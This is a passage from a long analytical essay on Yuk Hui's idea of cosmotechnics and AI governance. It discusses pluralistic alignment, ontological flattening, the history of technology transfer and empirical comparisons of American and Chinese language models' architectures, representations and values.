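Later in 2020, Wong turned his criticism to people who want human rights to serve as a universal framework for AI. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (Wong 2020) describes how someone with bad intentions can use culture to avoid an ethical demand. An official might claim that the local culture does not value privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. Wong nevertheless argues that defenders of human rights have neglected culture and need to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. He returned to the limits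 of human rights in *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025).

Wong's position is closer to that of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues than it first appears, because the excuse Wong worries about works best when a rule is vague. An official can reinterpret "respect privacy" indefinitely, but would find it much harder to reinterpret a rule that police need a judge's permission before running a face through a database. Agreement on practice can therefore answer Wong's worry if the practice is specific enough, though specific rules are also harder to agree on. Human dignity shows the problem with vague principles. Coeckelbergh (2025) reports the complaint that people have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

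Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, likes Ess's idea that people can find common ground through dialogue, but he doubts that nationalist governments will take part. As a fallback, he draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought people accept government because life without it would be worse for all of them. States could accept a few minimal AI rules for the same reason, whatever they think of one another's morals. The agreement would be a modus vivendi, but every party would have a strong reason to stay in it.

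### Pluralistic alignment

Engineers meet a version of this problem when they decide how a language model should answer people who disagree. In a common training method, human raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer. Developers often pool the ratings, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that this may leave the model with one consensus set of values. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build models that serve people with different values.

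*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment. Suppose someone asks a model whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the diagnosis before telling the family.

- *Overton pluralism:* The model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time.
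- *Steerable pluralism:* The model faithfully answers from a perspective that someone has chosen for it, such as that of a Catholic hospital.
- *Distributional pluralism:* Over many conversations, the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

To see how distributional pluralism works, suppose 90 people live in one region and 10 in another. In the large region 80% would tell the patient first, and in the small one 20% would. The rest would tell the family first. Across both regions, 74 of the 100 people (72 plus 2) would tell the patient first. A model that followed the majority would always answer "patient first". A model that matched the whole population would answer "patient first" in 74 conversations out of 100 and "family first" in the other 26.

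The second model is much closer to the population as a whole. It is within six percentage points of opinion in the large region but 54 points away in the small one. The result depends on which population the developer chose to match, and that choice isn't a mathematical one. Each user gets one answer, so no single user would see the diversity.

The other forms also require choices. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding badly could lead to false balance, in which a model gives a baseless opinion the same standing as a sound one. A steerable model needs shared rules about what it must never do, however people steer it, because it lets the answers vary, whereas the philosophers' pluralism keeps a rule fixed and lets the reasons for it vary.

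Engineers have made progress with all three. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adapt a model to a group's preferences using little information about the group. It also notes that models match the opinions in their training data to some extent even before fine-tuning. An earlier system for Overton pluralism combined a main model with several community-specific ones and used another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives.

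It is harder to establish whether a model has adopted the values it expresses. *Whose Alignment?* examined how closely models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one area, models were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended reasoning. Two loan officers could likewise approve the same applicants, one because of their incomes and the other because of their postcodes. The difference in their reasoning would go unnoticed until they assessed someone like a well-paid applicant from a poor district.

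There is also little evidence about what pluralistic models do for the people who use them. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, found that researchers mostly evaluate these models with automated metrics or expert annotators.

### Ontological flattening

Someone who shares Hui's view can object that none of this changes the machine. A steerable model might give a Confucian answer and then a Catholic one, but both are opinions about a world that the designers have already divided into categories. For the Confucians Hui describes, the resonance between Heaven and human beings was part of how the world worked, not an opinion about it.

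A steerable model makes cosmologies available on demand, as Heidegger thought tourism did to the Rhine. Zhang Zhidong at least wanted Chinese learning to govern the foreign machines, whereas in a steerable model it is only one of the settings.

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) turns this kind of objection into four conditions that people can check. He calls the problem *ontological flattening* and says it occurs when all four hold. First, people dispute a concept, or its meaning depends on its setting. Second, an AI system fixes the concept as a category, score or target. Third, disagreement and uncertainty disappear or become noise. Fourth, the people affected have no real way to challenge or change what the system has fixed.

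One of his cases is a project that involved the public far more than most. Over two years, researchers worked with 30 community organisations to improve a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, chose the better image in each pair by majority vote, and trained the model on the results.

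After the training, evaluators favoured the new model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons still came out neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral answer can mean, among other things, that the image doesn't show enough or that its good and bad points balance. A square full of trees might be comfortable at noon but frightening at midnight, so someone who refuses to choose may be giving the most accurate answer.

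Majority voting loses information in a similar way. Suppose four people prefer a square with steps and three wheelchair users prefer one with a ramp. The steps win, and if a model is trained only on the winner, its training data leaves out why the wheelchair users objected.

The case shows that a developer can consult people at length and still lose much of what they meant. But the lost meanings may not have belonged to another cosmology, since people from one neighbourhood could also disagree about steps and trees. Mushkani chose cases from his own research to suit the theme, and he treats them as illustrations rather than proof. Flattening is therefore a problem for pluralistic alignment, but it supports only part of Hui's argument.

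### What pluralists can answer

A pluralist can point out that engineers can change categories as well as outputs. *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (Koch, Bella and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of digital dictionaries took a structure built for English and attached other languages to it, which left gaps wherever the vocabularies did not match. Chinese, for instance, has separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother, so a dictionary that links both to the English "brother" loses the distinction.

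India later built its own lexicon around Hindi, and researchers found ways to combine it with the English one while keeping concepts found in only one of them. Koch and colleagues work on LiveLanguage, a database that extends this effort to small and minority languages. They admit that it began with the English-centred format and still partly follows it. Even so, people who wanted different categories changed the data model itself, which is much closer to what Hui asks for than adding a Confucian setting to a chatbot.

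Pluralists can also say that every technology has to simplify. The hospital model that learns traditional Chinese diagnoses would have to define an imbalance, even though experienced doctors disagree on what counts as one, so it could oversimplify Chinese medicine as badly as another model oversimplifies a public square. Mushkani accepts that AI needs categories. He thinks simplification is acceptable if the system has a limited scope, its developers explain their choices and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or have the categories revised.

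He calls this *procedural pluralism*, because it gives people a say over how a system works as well as a variety of answers. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an index that would score AI developers on it. Under this index, a public consultation earns credit only if there is a record of what the developer did with people's suggestions, and an ordinary feedback form earns none.

The objection about categories is also a weak one against rules for developers and governments. A law against mass surveillance or a duty to screen DNA orders governs what people do, and it can have the same effect whether or not a model has a category for Dao.

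Procedural pluralism creates a difficulty for pluralists because it gives everyone affected a right to object, including people who are expected to keep quiet in their own tradition. Mushkani recognises that some worldviews are incompatible with equal standing for other people, and he wants public procedures for excluding those worldviews. A pluralist who insists on equal standing everywhere is a universalist about that norm. Hui cannot consistently object to this, since he also rejects relativism.

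## Whether cultures have their own technologies, and who speaks for them

Hui left historians to find out whether different cosmologies led people to make different things. Joseph Needham gathered much of the relevant evidence, and many of the Chinese inventions he studied spread beyond China. Papermakers were working in Baghdad by about 800 and in Spain by the twelfth century, and they made good paper for readers unfamiliar with Dao.

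### Inventions that travelled

Gunpowder and the compass are better evidence for Hui. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder by the ninth century, probably while looking for elixirs of long life, and its Chinese name still means "fire medicine". Chinese diviners used magnetic needles to align houses and graves with the flow of ch'i before sailors used them to steer. In both cases people seem to have made the discovery partly because of their cosmology, and Hui's argument depends on causes of this kind.

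But neither invention needed that cosmology afterwards. European gunners used gunpowder effectively without Chinese alchemy. Historians disagree about whether European sailors got the compass from China or invented it independently. If they got it from China, it worked without the ideas that had produced it. Independent invention would be a bigger problem for Hui, because people with a different cosmology would have arrived at the same device.

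In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, Hui argues that Needham's work supports his position. He notes that Needham warned against treating Chinese and Western science as earlier and later stages of one history, and believed Chinese scientific thought had always been organic rather than mechanistic. Hui takes this as a reason to study different "regimes" of scientific and technological thought. But Needham also compared the sciences of different civilisations to rivers flowing into one sea. The compass fits that image well, because it had local origins but was later used much more widely.

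Hui accepts that techniques can spread from one culture to another. In *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, Hui (2017) borrows Leroi-Gourhan's picture of a "technical milieu" as a membrane between the inside and the outside of an ethnic group. Because the membrane is permeable, a people could take in foreign techniques and still remain distinct. Hui thinks this stopped working when the difference in power became too large. Stronger countries exported their knowledge and values along with their machines, and after the Opium Wars China could no longer maintain its own membrane.

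This account plausibly explains why Baghdad, which took up papermaking under no military threat from China, fared differently from Canton. But it attributes the damage to power rather than cosmology. English handloom weavers lost their craft to English power looms in the early nineteenth century, though they shared the mill owners' religion and much of their view of nature.

### A water wheel in California

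In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham compares Chinese immigrants and Americans who mined similar ground during the California gold rush. The immigrants introduced a human-powered water wheel that pumped water into dry streambeds so that miners could wash gold from the gravel. Someone had to work the wheel while the others panned, and they all shared the profits equally. Mitcham says individualist Americans found this arrangement difficult.

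That comes close to the comparison Hui needs, but the two groups did not work on equal terms. California taxed foreign miners, and Chinese miners often worked claims others had abandoned, where the gravel was profitable only with extra labour. American miners also pooled their labour when it suited them, forming companies in the 1850s to dam whole rivers and dig up the beds.

The wheel is better evidence that some devices need people with particular habits. A wheel that takes several people to run is not much use to miners who don't trust one another to divide the gold. But this kind of trust is social, and miners can have it without any theory of Heaven.

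Hui gave writing as another example when Anders Dunker interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in 2020. He said that Chinese characters and the Latin alphabet both store memory outside the body but have very different philosophical foundations. The great majority of Chinese characters include a part that hints at pronunciation, so Mitcham's suggestion that they represent things rather than sounds is mostly wrong. The script has affected machines, though. Thousands of characters won't fit on a keyboard, so people in China usually type the sound of a word in Latin letters and pick the right characters from a list. Engineers built a different system because the script was different, and they could do so without a different cosmology.

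Hui's other example came from his childhood in Hong Kong, where his father kept a Chinese pharmacy. Gatherers walked mountain paths to find the herbs, and some plants had to have their poison removed before use. Hui told Dunker that he does not think Chinese medicine is better than Western medicine. A patient with an aggressive cancer may need surgery at once, and Chinese medicine can help her recover afterwards.

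The pharmacist and the surgeon have different technics, training and ideas of what a body is, but a patient who belongs to one culture may use both. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give each culture its own technology. The history supports distinct traditions of practice, which trades and schools hand down and which people can join, leave or combine. It gives much less support to the idea that a whole civilisation has one technics that follows from its cosmology.

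### The charge that Hui treats civilisations as fixed wholes

Several critics think Hui makes this mistake. In *Technology After Hegemony*, a review of Hui's *Art and Cosmotechnics*, Norton (2022) admires the project but finds that its phrasing often falls back on essentialism, the idea that each culture has a fixed inner nature. Hui describes European thought as "tragic" because it starts from opposites that clash, and says Chinese thought treats opposites as continuous, as yin contains some yang. At one point he suggests treating the United States and Europe as a single entity in art and philosophy, which leaves no obvious place for the Navajo or the Cree.

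Norton also complains that the book has hardly any concrete examples, and he takes one from Hui's first book. At a workshop of the W3C, which sets standards for the web, a European programmer proposed ordering objects like a family tree. Participants from China and Japan pointed out that their languages have separate terms for relatives on the mother's and the father's side. This is a good example of a local assumption inside a technical standard, but it is a small one, and noticing it did not require a contrast between tragic Greeks and harmonious Chinese.

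Chinese thinkers also disagreed about the cosmos. Qiu (2025), reviewing *Art and Cosmotechnics*, points out that Confucians such as Mencius saw the cosmic order as humane and believed that people who follow Heaven do well, while in Daoism the cosmic order can be indifferent. In the *Daodejing*, Heaven and earth treat all things as straw dogs, which people threw away after a ritual. Qiu objects that Hui does not address this conflict. The disagreement matters because Hui defines cosmotechnics as the unification of the cosmic and the moral, and the two schools differ on whether the cosmos is moral.

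The timeline of thinkers in Hui's 2016 book also lists Mozi, whose followers built defences for besieged cities and wrote definitions of geometrical figures. Their school died out, but they were as Chinese as the Confucians.

Miedzybłocki (2022), in *Filozoficzny spór globalizmu z lokalnością*, a Polish article on Hui, makes the same point about the West. French, German and American thinkers developed different philosophies of technology, so there is no single "West". He also argues that Hui brings in a new universalism from China. Hui offers "cosmotechnics" as a concept for every culture, but Miedzybłocki thinks it depends on *ganying*, the Confucian and Daoist doctrine of resonance between Heaven and human beings. Other cultures might need other concepts to describe how they relate to technology.

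Hui could answer that he uses the idea of unifying cosmic and moral order as a neutral outline, which the Cree and the ancient Greeks fill in differently. That works for the Cree hunter but less well for the modern West. Hui told the Institute of Network Cultures that cosmology there has given way to astrophysics, and that the universe is now only something to explore and exploit. If that counted as uniting the cosmic and the moral, almost anything would. So the concept either has a definite meaning that is distinctly Chinese or is loose enough to fit every culture. Hui has particular reason to worry about this, because he objected when Europeans took Prometheus for a universal figure.

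### Reinvention instead of recovery

Hui rejected fixed traditions years before these critics wrote. He said that for cultures without a Western modernity, "going back is a trap, mere adaptation is oblivion". He told the Institute of Network Cultures in 2017 that people have to "desubstantialize" tradition, or stop treating it as a finished thing that one people owns. In his view, treating it that way has led to nationalism, which separates an authentic self from everyone else, and to a culture industry that sells heritage, as China's "creative towns" try to do.

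He also defined locality for Dunker as a system of knowledge, or episteme, rather than an ethnic group. Foucault found several successive epistemes in Europe alone, so under this definition a civilisation has no permanent character. It also means that a Chinese pharmacist in Toronto can belong to a locality that a banker in Shanghai does not belong to.

In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui also says that every non-European culture, not only China, has to set out its own cosmotechnics and the history of that cosmotechnics. In a footnote to his doubts about restoring indigenous ontologies, he admits that the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro disagrees and considers the way Amazonian peoples see the world anything but obsolete. They disagree partly about who is reinventing what, since an Amazonian community that still lives by its cosmology may not want a philosopher to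 tell it that the cosmology is obsolete.

Hui's comments on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", seem to weaken the charge of a Chinese universalism. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wants to revive this old Chinese idea of world order, but Hui told Dunker that it no longer works. It depended on an emperor who was the son of Heaven, and Heaven is now where China and other big nations keep satellites. Someone who wanted to export a Chinese world order would be unlikely to reject the most famous version of it.

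These replies answer the charge of essentialism fairly well, at least as far as Hui's intentions go, but they also require him to give up some of his historical claims. If people must invent a cosmotechnics now, the contrast between tragic Europe and harmonious China is at most a source of ideas, and he should not use it to describe how Europeans and Chinese think. The phrase "every culture must reflect" raises another difficulty, because only people can reflect, and people from the same culture reach different conclusions.

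### Who gets to answer for China

In 1923 the linguist Chao Yuen Ren wrote a tune for the Science Society of China, and Hu Shi, one of the country's best-known intellectuals, wrote the words. The singers say that they do not worship nature, and that they will beat him and boil him until he obeys, and make him push their wagons and deliver their letters. Hui quotes the song, in his own translation, to show how completely a Western view of nature had spread. But Hu Shi knew the Confucian classics and chose to write these words. Anyone who says the song is not really Chinese is claiming to know better than he did what a Chinese person may think.

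Something similar happened in 2017, when the French scholar Bruno Latour went to Shanghai and Beijing to ask Chinese colleagues to help him rethink climate change. Mitcham sat in on some of the meetings and found them unsatisfying. Latour wanted Chinese perspectives and treated the scholars as representatives of a civilisation, but they had come as academics and were more interested in his own theory of how people and things form networks.

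Such misunderstandings do little harm among professors, but they matter more when a government claims to speak for a culture and says that outsiders have no standing to criticise it. Miedzybłocki notes that protecting a local sphere can free a country from colonial influence but also close it to whatever its rulers dislike, including foreign websites and newspapers. Hui called the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, the most significant technical membrane still in existence, and added that China could build it only thanks to Silicon Valley. The firewall keeps out American platforms, but it also stops readers in China from freely choosing their newspapers.

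Mitcham describes a related misuse in the West. After scholars argued that societies help to construct scientific knowledge, some opponents of climate research used the idea to dismiss evidence, as if powerful people could construct whatever knowledge suited them. A ministry of information could make similar use of the argument that technology expresses culture.

Hui is usually alert to powerful people who claim to speak for others. According to CCCB Lab, he has quoted the German jurist Carl Schmitt's warning that "Whoever invokes 'humanity' wants to cheat." Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, but his warning is reasonable when applied to empires. It applies just as well to officials who invoke "the Chinese people" or "Western civilisation".

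### Heidegger's language of home

Hui's heavy reliance on Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, adds to the worry about nationalism. Geert Lovink, who interviewed Hui for the Institute of Network Cultures, asked why China should need "a German fascist philosopher". He reminded Hui that in 1936 Heidegger had called for the defence of Europe against Asiatics and the rootless. Hui replied that Heidegger had connected modern technology with the history of Western metaphysics, and that he used Heidegger's work to expose its limits.

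In the same interview Hui attacked what he calls "metaphysical fascism", the idea that a people can cure the ills of modernity by coming home to its own original thought. He found it in Heidegger and in the Kyoto School, whose philosophers hoped to "overcome modernity" during the Second World War. They drew on a Buddhist idea of absolute nothingness, which they set against the Western concern with being. Hui says this homecoming ended in fascism and imperialism. He has since taken the opposite starting point. The Japanese edition of *Post-Europe* opens from the standpoint of someone who has lost their home, according to Digital Milieu's *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 1* (2022), a page on his website that also carries later news.

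Hui also finds metaphysical fascism in Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian political theorist who calls himself a Heideggerian. Dugin thinks liberalism was about the individual, communism about the class, and fascism about the nation or race. His own "fourth political theory" is about *Dasein*, Heidegger's word for the kind of being that humans have. Hui observes that Dugin equates "the global" with the modern world and "the local" with Russian tradition, and calls him a true reactionary.

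Hui told Dunker that Dugin misreads Heidegger, who wanted to transform modern technology rather than resist it. This may be right, but it is a poor reason to reject Dugin's politics, since Heidegger presumably understood his own philosophy and still joined the Nazi party. Hui's better reason is that Dugin gives a tradition to a people and then defends it against outsiders, whereas Hui wants people to change their traditions.

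Hui has criticised localism in his own city for the same reason. The folklore scholar Wan Chin argued that Hong Kong should be a city-state, with a local culture made up of colonial history and customs from the Song dynasty. Hui called this an awkward new racism against mainland Chinese. Beijing can use an argument for locality against Washington, but a Hong Kong nativist can then use the same argument against Beijing, and the concept of culture does not determine which of them is entitled to it.

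Hui's work has attracted readers on the far left as well as nationalists. Frey's *Sketch of a Communist Political Doctrine*, the preface to the French edition of Hui's book on China, connects cosmotechnics with the revolutionary politics of Tiqqun, a French far-left group to which Frey once belonged.

### Neoreaction

Hui's distance from the American right is easier to see. The *neoreactionaries* are writers, among them the programmer Curtis Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land, who think that democracy and equality have weakened the West. The investor Peter Thiel has backed Yarvin's company and shares some of their views. In a 2017 essay, Hui explains them through Hegel's "unhappy consciousness", the state of noticing a contradiction and not knowing how to get past it. He argues that they were content with globalisation while the West came out ahead, but blame the Enlightenment now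 that other countries have caught up.

Some of them admire China because they believe it can take in any technology without resistance, with no liberal scruples to slow it down. Hui calls this fantasy "sinofuturism". On this view, Shanghai and Singapore have given up politics for productivity. Hui thinks Land is projecting his own wishes onto cities he observes from outside.

Yet Hui also criticises Enlightenment universalism, and he ended the essay by asking thinkers to "fragment the world according to difference". That phrase might appeal to Yarvin, who once proposed replacing existing countries with thousands of small states run like companies. But Yarvin wants to break up political authority and give each piece to an owner, while Hui wants people to have several ways of knowing and making.

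In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), written after Donald Trump's second election victory, Hui is more careful about pluralism. He asks how anyone can be sure that it "isn't just a disguised monism", thinking of Schmitt and Dugin, who both defended a world of several great powers. He also insists that the East cannot fight the West by giving up reason, and that people have to expand reason beyond the West in a way that lets differences flourish.

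In the same essay, Hui says that East and West are now pursuing the same plan with the same technology, and that people who call for respect between cultures misunderstand a struggle over power. If he is right, this weakens any government's defense of its surveillance system as an expression of national culture, because the system is not distinctively Chinese or Russian.

### What Dussel noticed

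Enrique Dussel, an Argentine-born philosopher who spent much of his career in Mexico, also wanted to move beyond a modernity defined by Europe. His goal was *transmodernity*, in which cultures that Europeans had pushed aside would learn from modernity, criticise it from their own standpoint, and talk to one another as well as to Europe.

Hui agrees that world history should not follow a European sequence from premodern to modern to postmodern. But he objects that technology hardly figures in Dussel's theory of transmodernity. He does not see how cultures can hold a dialogue while one technological force is transforming all of them, and he says recent decades have brought wars instead. He also opposes the search for a Chinese or Japanese modernity. He thinks such a modernity probably never existed and that searching for it might feed nationalism. He prefers the "non-modern", meaning forms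 of knowledge that resist becoming modern and could still have a future.

Hui is right that Dussel says too little about technology. A treaty of mutual respect between two villages would not do much if both depended on the same company for their seeds. But in a passage that Hui quotes, Dussel wants to repair relations between women and men, between races and between classes, as well as between the West and the Third World. Many of these relations exist within a single culture, and Dussel saw that people can be disadvantaged within their own culture. Hui criticises what the passage leaves out about technology but does not discuss these internal inequalities.

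### Beyond the nation-state

*Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) is Hui's fullest attempt at a political theory. In *Máquina y Soberanía*, a review of the Spanish edition, Blaustein (2026) says that the book's main aim is a "planetary thinking" that goes beyond nation-states. Hegel described ethical life as moving from the family to civil society, where people pursue private interests, and then to the state. Hui adds a fourth stage, the planetary. Planetary thinking would rise above the interests of states, as Hegel's state was supposed to rise above private interests. Hegel rejected any authority over states, and in Hui's view this condemned them to permanent conflict.

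Hui then considers Schmitt's alternative, the *Großraum* or "great space", a bloc of several peoples united by one political idea. Schmitt hoped that a few such blocs would check Anglo-American power. Blaustein reports that Hui finds this alternative inadequate. Hui's example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances railways, ports and other projects abroad. He thinks the initiative hides a new kind of colonialism, in which China gives resources and technology in return for power and control. This clear criticism of Chinese policy makes it hard to suspect him of writing on China's behalf.

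According to Blaustein, Hui sees two ways forward. States could combine with AI to administer everything, or people could build a planetary digital infrastructure that no state controls. Hui prefers the second, and he thinks technodiversity would help restore democracy, because citizens have become users who can only adapt to algorithms they did not choose. The "epistemological diplomacy" he called for in 2020 would also preserve regional techniques and use them to rethink global problems.

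Schmitt's blocs, or Großräume, differ from one another, but a single political idea holds within each. In Blaustein's account, Hui mainly objects that such blocs cannot protect the differences between them from a technology that makes everything alike. That objection is fair, but for a dissenter in Minsk or Tehran, the uniformity within the bloc is a more immediate problem.

### What the replies offer a dissenter

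If a ministry installed facial recognition cameras in every stairwell and said that they expressed Confucian harmony, a tenant could use Hui's work to object on three grounds. The cameras use the same technology as cameras in London, so nothing about them is Confucian. The ministry does not own Confucianism, because no tradition is a finished thing that anyone can own. And officials who present a struggle for power as a matter of culture are using culture as an excuse, as Wong also warned.

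These are good arguments, and they would embarrass many ministries, but the first two work only because this ministry's claim is false. A more sincere ministry could spend years reinventing Confucian thought and build an original system that watches families to keep them in harmony. It would have done what Hui asks, and the tenant would still have a camera in her stairwell.

The tenant needs a rule she can use against that ministry whether or not the technology is authentic. Hui's rejection of relativism implies that such rules exist, and *Machine and Sovereignty* suggests where he might find one. Blaustein says Hui follows Hegel in defining freedom as rational self-determination, and extends it from the nation to the whole planet. If that freedom belongs to each person, the tenant can claim it against her own government, but then Hui has accepted a universal norm much like the ones he is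 suspicious of. If it belongs to cultures or to humanity as a whole, someone will have to exercise it on her behalf, and that could well be the ministry.

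## Whether AI is becoming the same everywhere, and whether sameness is dangerous

Hui thinks East and West are building the same technology, and researchers can test part of that claim by comparing American and Chinese AI. The result depends on which of four layers they compare: the hardware and design of the models, the data they learn from, the values they express, or the purposes people build them for. Two systems could run on the same chips but give different moral advice, or both be built to sell shoes even though their chips differ. Hui cares most about purposes, but researchers have measured them less than the other layers.

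### Chips and architecture

The *architecture* of a language model is the arrangement of its parts. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, compares the leading open models part by part and finds them structurally close to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Llama 4, from the American company Meta, is very similar to DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a few months earlier. Both models divide parts of the network into "experts" and use a router to activate only a few of them for each piece of text. This *mixture-of-experts* design saves computation, since DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion at a time.

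The details vary more. DeepSeek V3 activates nine small experts at a time, while Llama 4 activates two large ones, and the two models save memory in different ways. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares a South Korean model with one American and three Chinese models. The only component all five share is SiLU, a simple formula applied inside the network. But all five are mixture-of-experts models, so how similar they look depends on the level of detail. In Leroi-Gourhan's terms, the mixture of experts resembles a technical tendency and the number of experts a technical fact. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common recipe, but also several designs that remain in dispute, including models with a million experts.

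These similarities fit Hui's description of the world better than his explanation of it. Engineers in Hangzhou and California read one another's papers and all have limited computing power, so a design that saves computation spreads for practical reasons, much as a lighter wheel would. Hui could reply that the wish to use every chip efficiently is itself a cosmology. That may be so, but then any efficient machine would count as confirming his theory, and the spread of efficient designs could not test it.

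Hardware has recently become more diverse. Chinese developers had relied almost entirely on Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, its technical report covered tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei also adapted its own equivalent of CUDA to run V4. Quartz (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training ran on Huawei's chips.

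The change matters a great deal to a government that fears losing access to American chips. But the same model runs on both kinds of chip, so Hui would presumably still call it mono-technology, as he did with better Chinese 5G.

### Training data and what models learn from it

Much less is public about training data. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for V4. The number of languages reveals little without their proportions, since a language can be included but make up only a tiny share of the text. Qwen3's data also included synthetic text, which is generated by AI models. A model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's habits as well as its facts.

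Researchers can also compare what models learn from their data. A model turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that changing appearances reflect a fixed reality. If they are right, a model from Beijing and a model from Seattle might agree because both represent the same reality accurately.

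Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured similarity. Some common measures rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to score highly by chance. To measure how much similarity chance alone would produce, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings, so that one model's representation of a cat might be compared with another's representation of a lorry.

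After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall layout disappeared, but the models still tended to agree on which items were nearest to any given item. This agreement is harder to dismiss as an effect of model size, because if each of 1,001 items has ten nearest neighbours, two unrelated models will share an average of 1% of those neighbours, however large the models are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that earlier studies disagreed largely because they used different criteria for similarity.

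Some of the remaining similarity may come from the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of score is easily inflated, so the exact gap may not be reliable. *Convergence Without Understanding* also reports that models with similar representations can still reason differently, and compares them to mammals, whose brains detect edges in much the same way although the animals behave very differently.

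*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar internal structures do not show that models have captured reality. The models may only have captured whatever produced their data, which for a model trained on the internet is a mixture of the world and what people post about it. An image model and a text model might both place cats near tigers because cats resemble tigers, but they might also both place weddings near white dresses because of who posts the photographs, though Chinese brides traditionally wore red.

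The remaining agreement between models about which items are neighbours is therefore some evidence that models converge on the world, but nobody yet knows how much of it concerns animals such as tigers and how much concerns cultural products such as dresses. A good experiment would train models on text and pictures from separate cultures and check which neighbours they still shared.

### Whose values the models express

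Researchers can compare the values of models with those of people by giving both the same survey. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One had 36 items on moral priorities such as loyalty and fairness. The other had 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

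All the models answered the World Values Survey questions more like American participants than Chinese ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, their similarity to the Americans was 0.30 higher, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, made little difference.

The result for moral priorities is less clear. The models' answers were closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, but so were the average Chinese answers, by a slight and smaller margin.

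This strongly supports Hui. The Chinese government requires the country's models to embed socialist values, yet Chinese companies still built models that answer like Americans. Zhang Zhidong's hope of keeping Chinese learning intact inside a Western tool seems to have failed even when Chinese engineers made the tool. But a model could follow the official line on Taiwan and still answer like an American about divorce. Haslett and colleagues' survey questions do not cover politics, partly because there were no Chinese responses to the questions about political regimes.

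Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website, and scored the answers on six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. The models followed the patterns of their home countries. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

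However, for this comparison the researchers used only the statements on which the two groups had answered differently, so they learned the direction of the differences but not how common they were. Both studies could therefore be right. Chinese models may be closer to Americans overall and still lean towards China where they differ from American models.

The measurements are also unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models on ten survey questions that researchers use to place countries on a cultural map. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, landed in the self-expression half, where Western countries cluster. But a friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations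 of model and question, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models.

That last figure partly reflects how similar the models are. Nguyen and Ahmad divided the noise by the spread between models, so if the models gave nearly identical answers, even a little noise would be large compared with the differences between them. Their results cast doubt on any claim that a particular model sits close to a country such as Sweden, but much less on the general lean towards the West.

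Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, found more stable differences among 20 American, Chinese, Russian and French models. They used a Google model to generate 224 short scenarios, which experts screened. Each scenario offered two defensible choices, such as a more religious and a more secular one. Changing details such as the topic or the model's role moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. The order also held when the researchers gave 11 of the models the scenarios in Russian.

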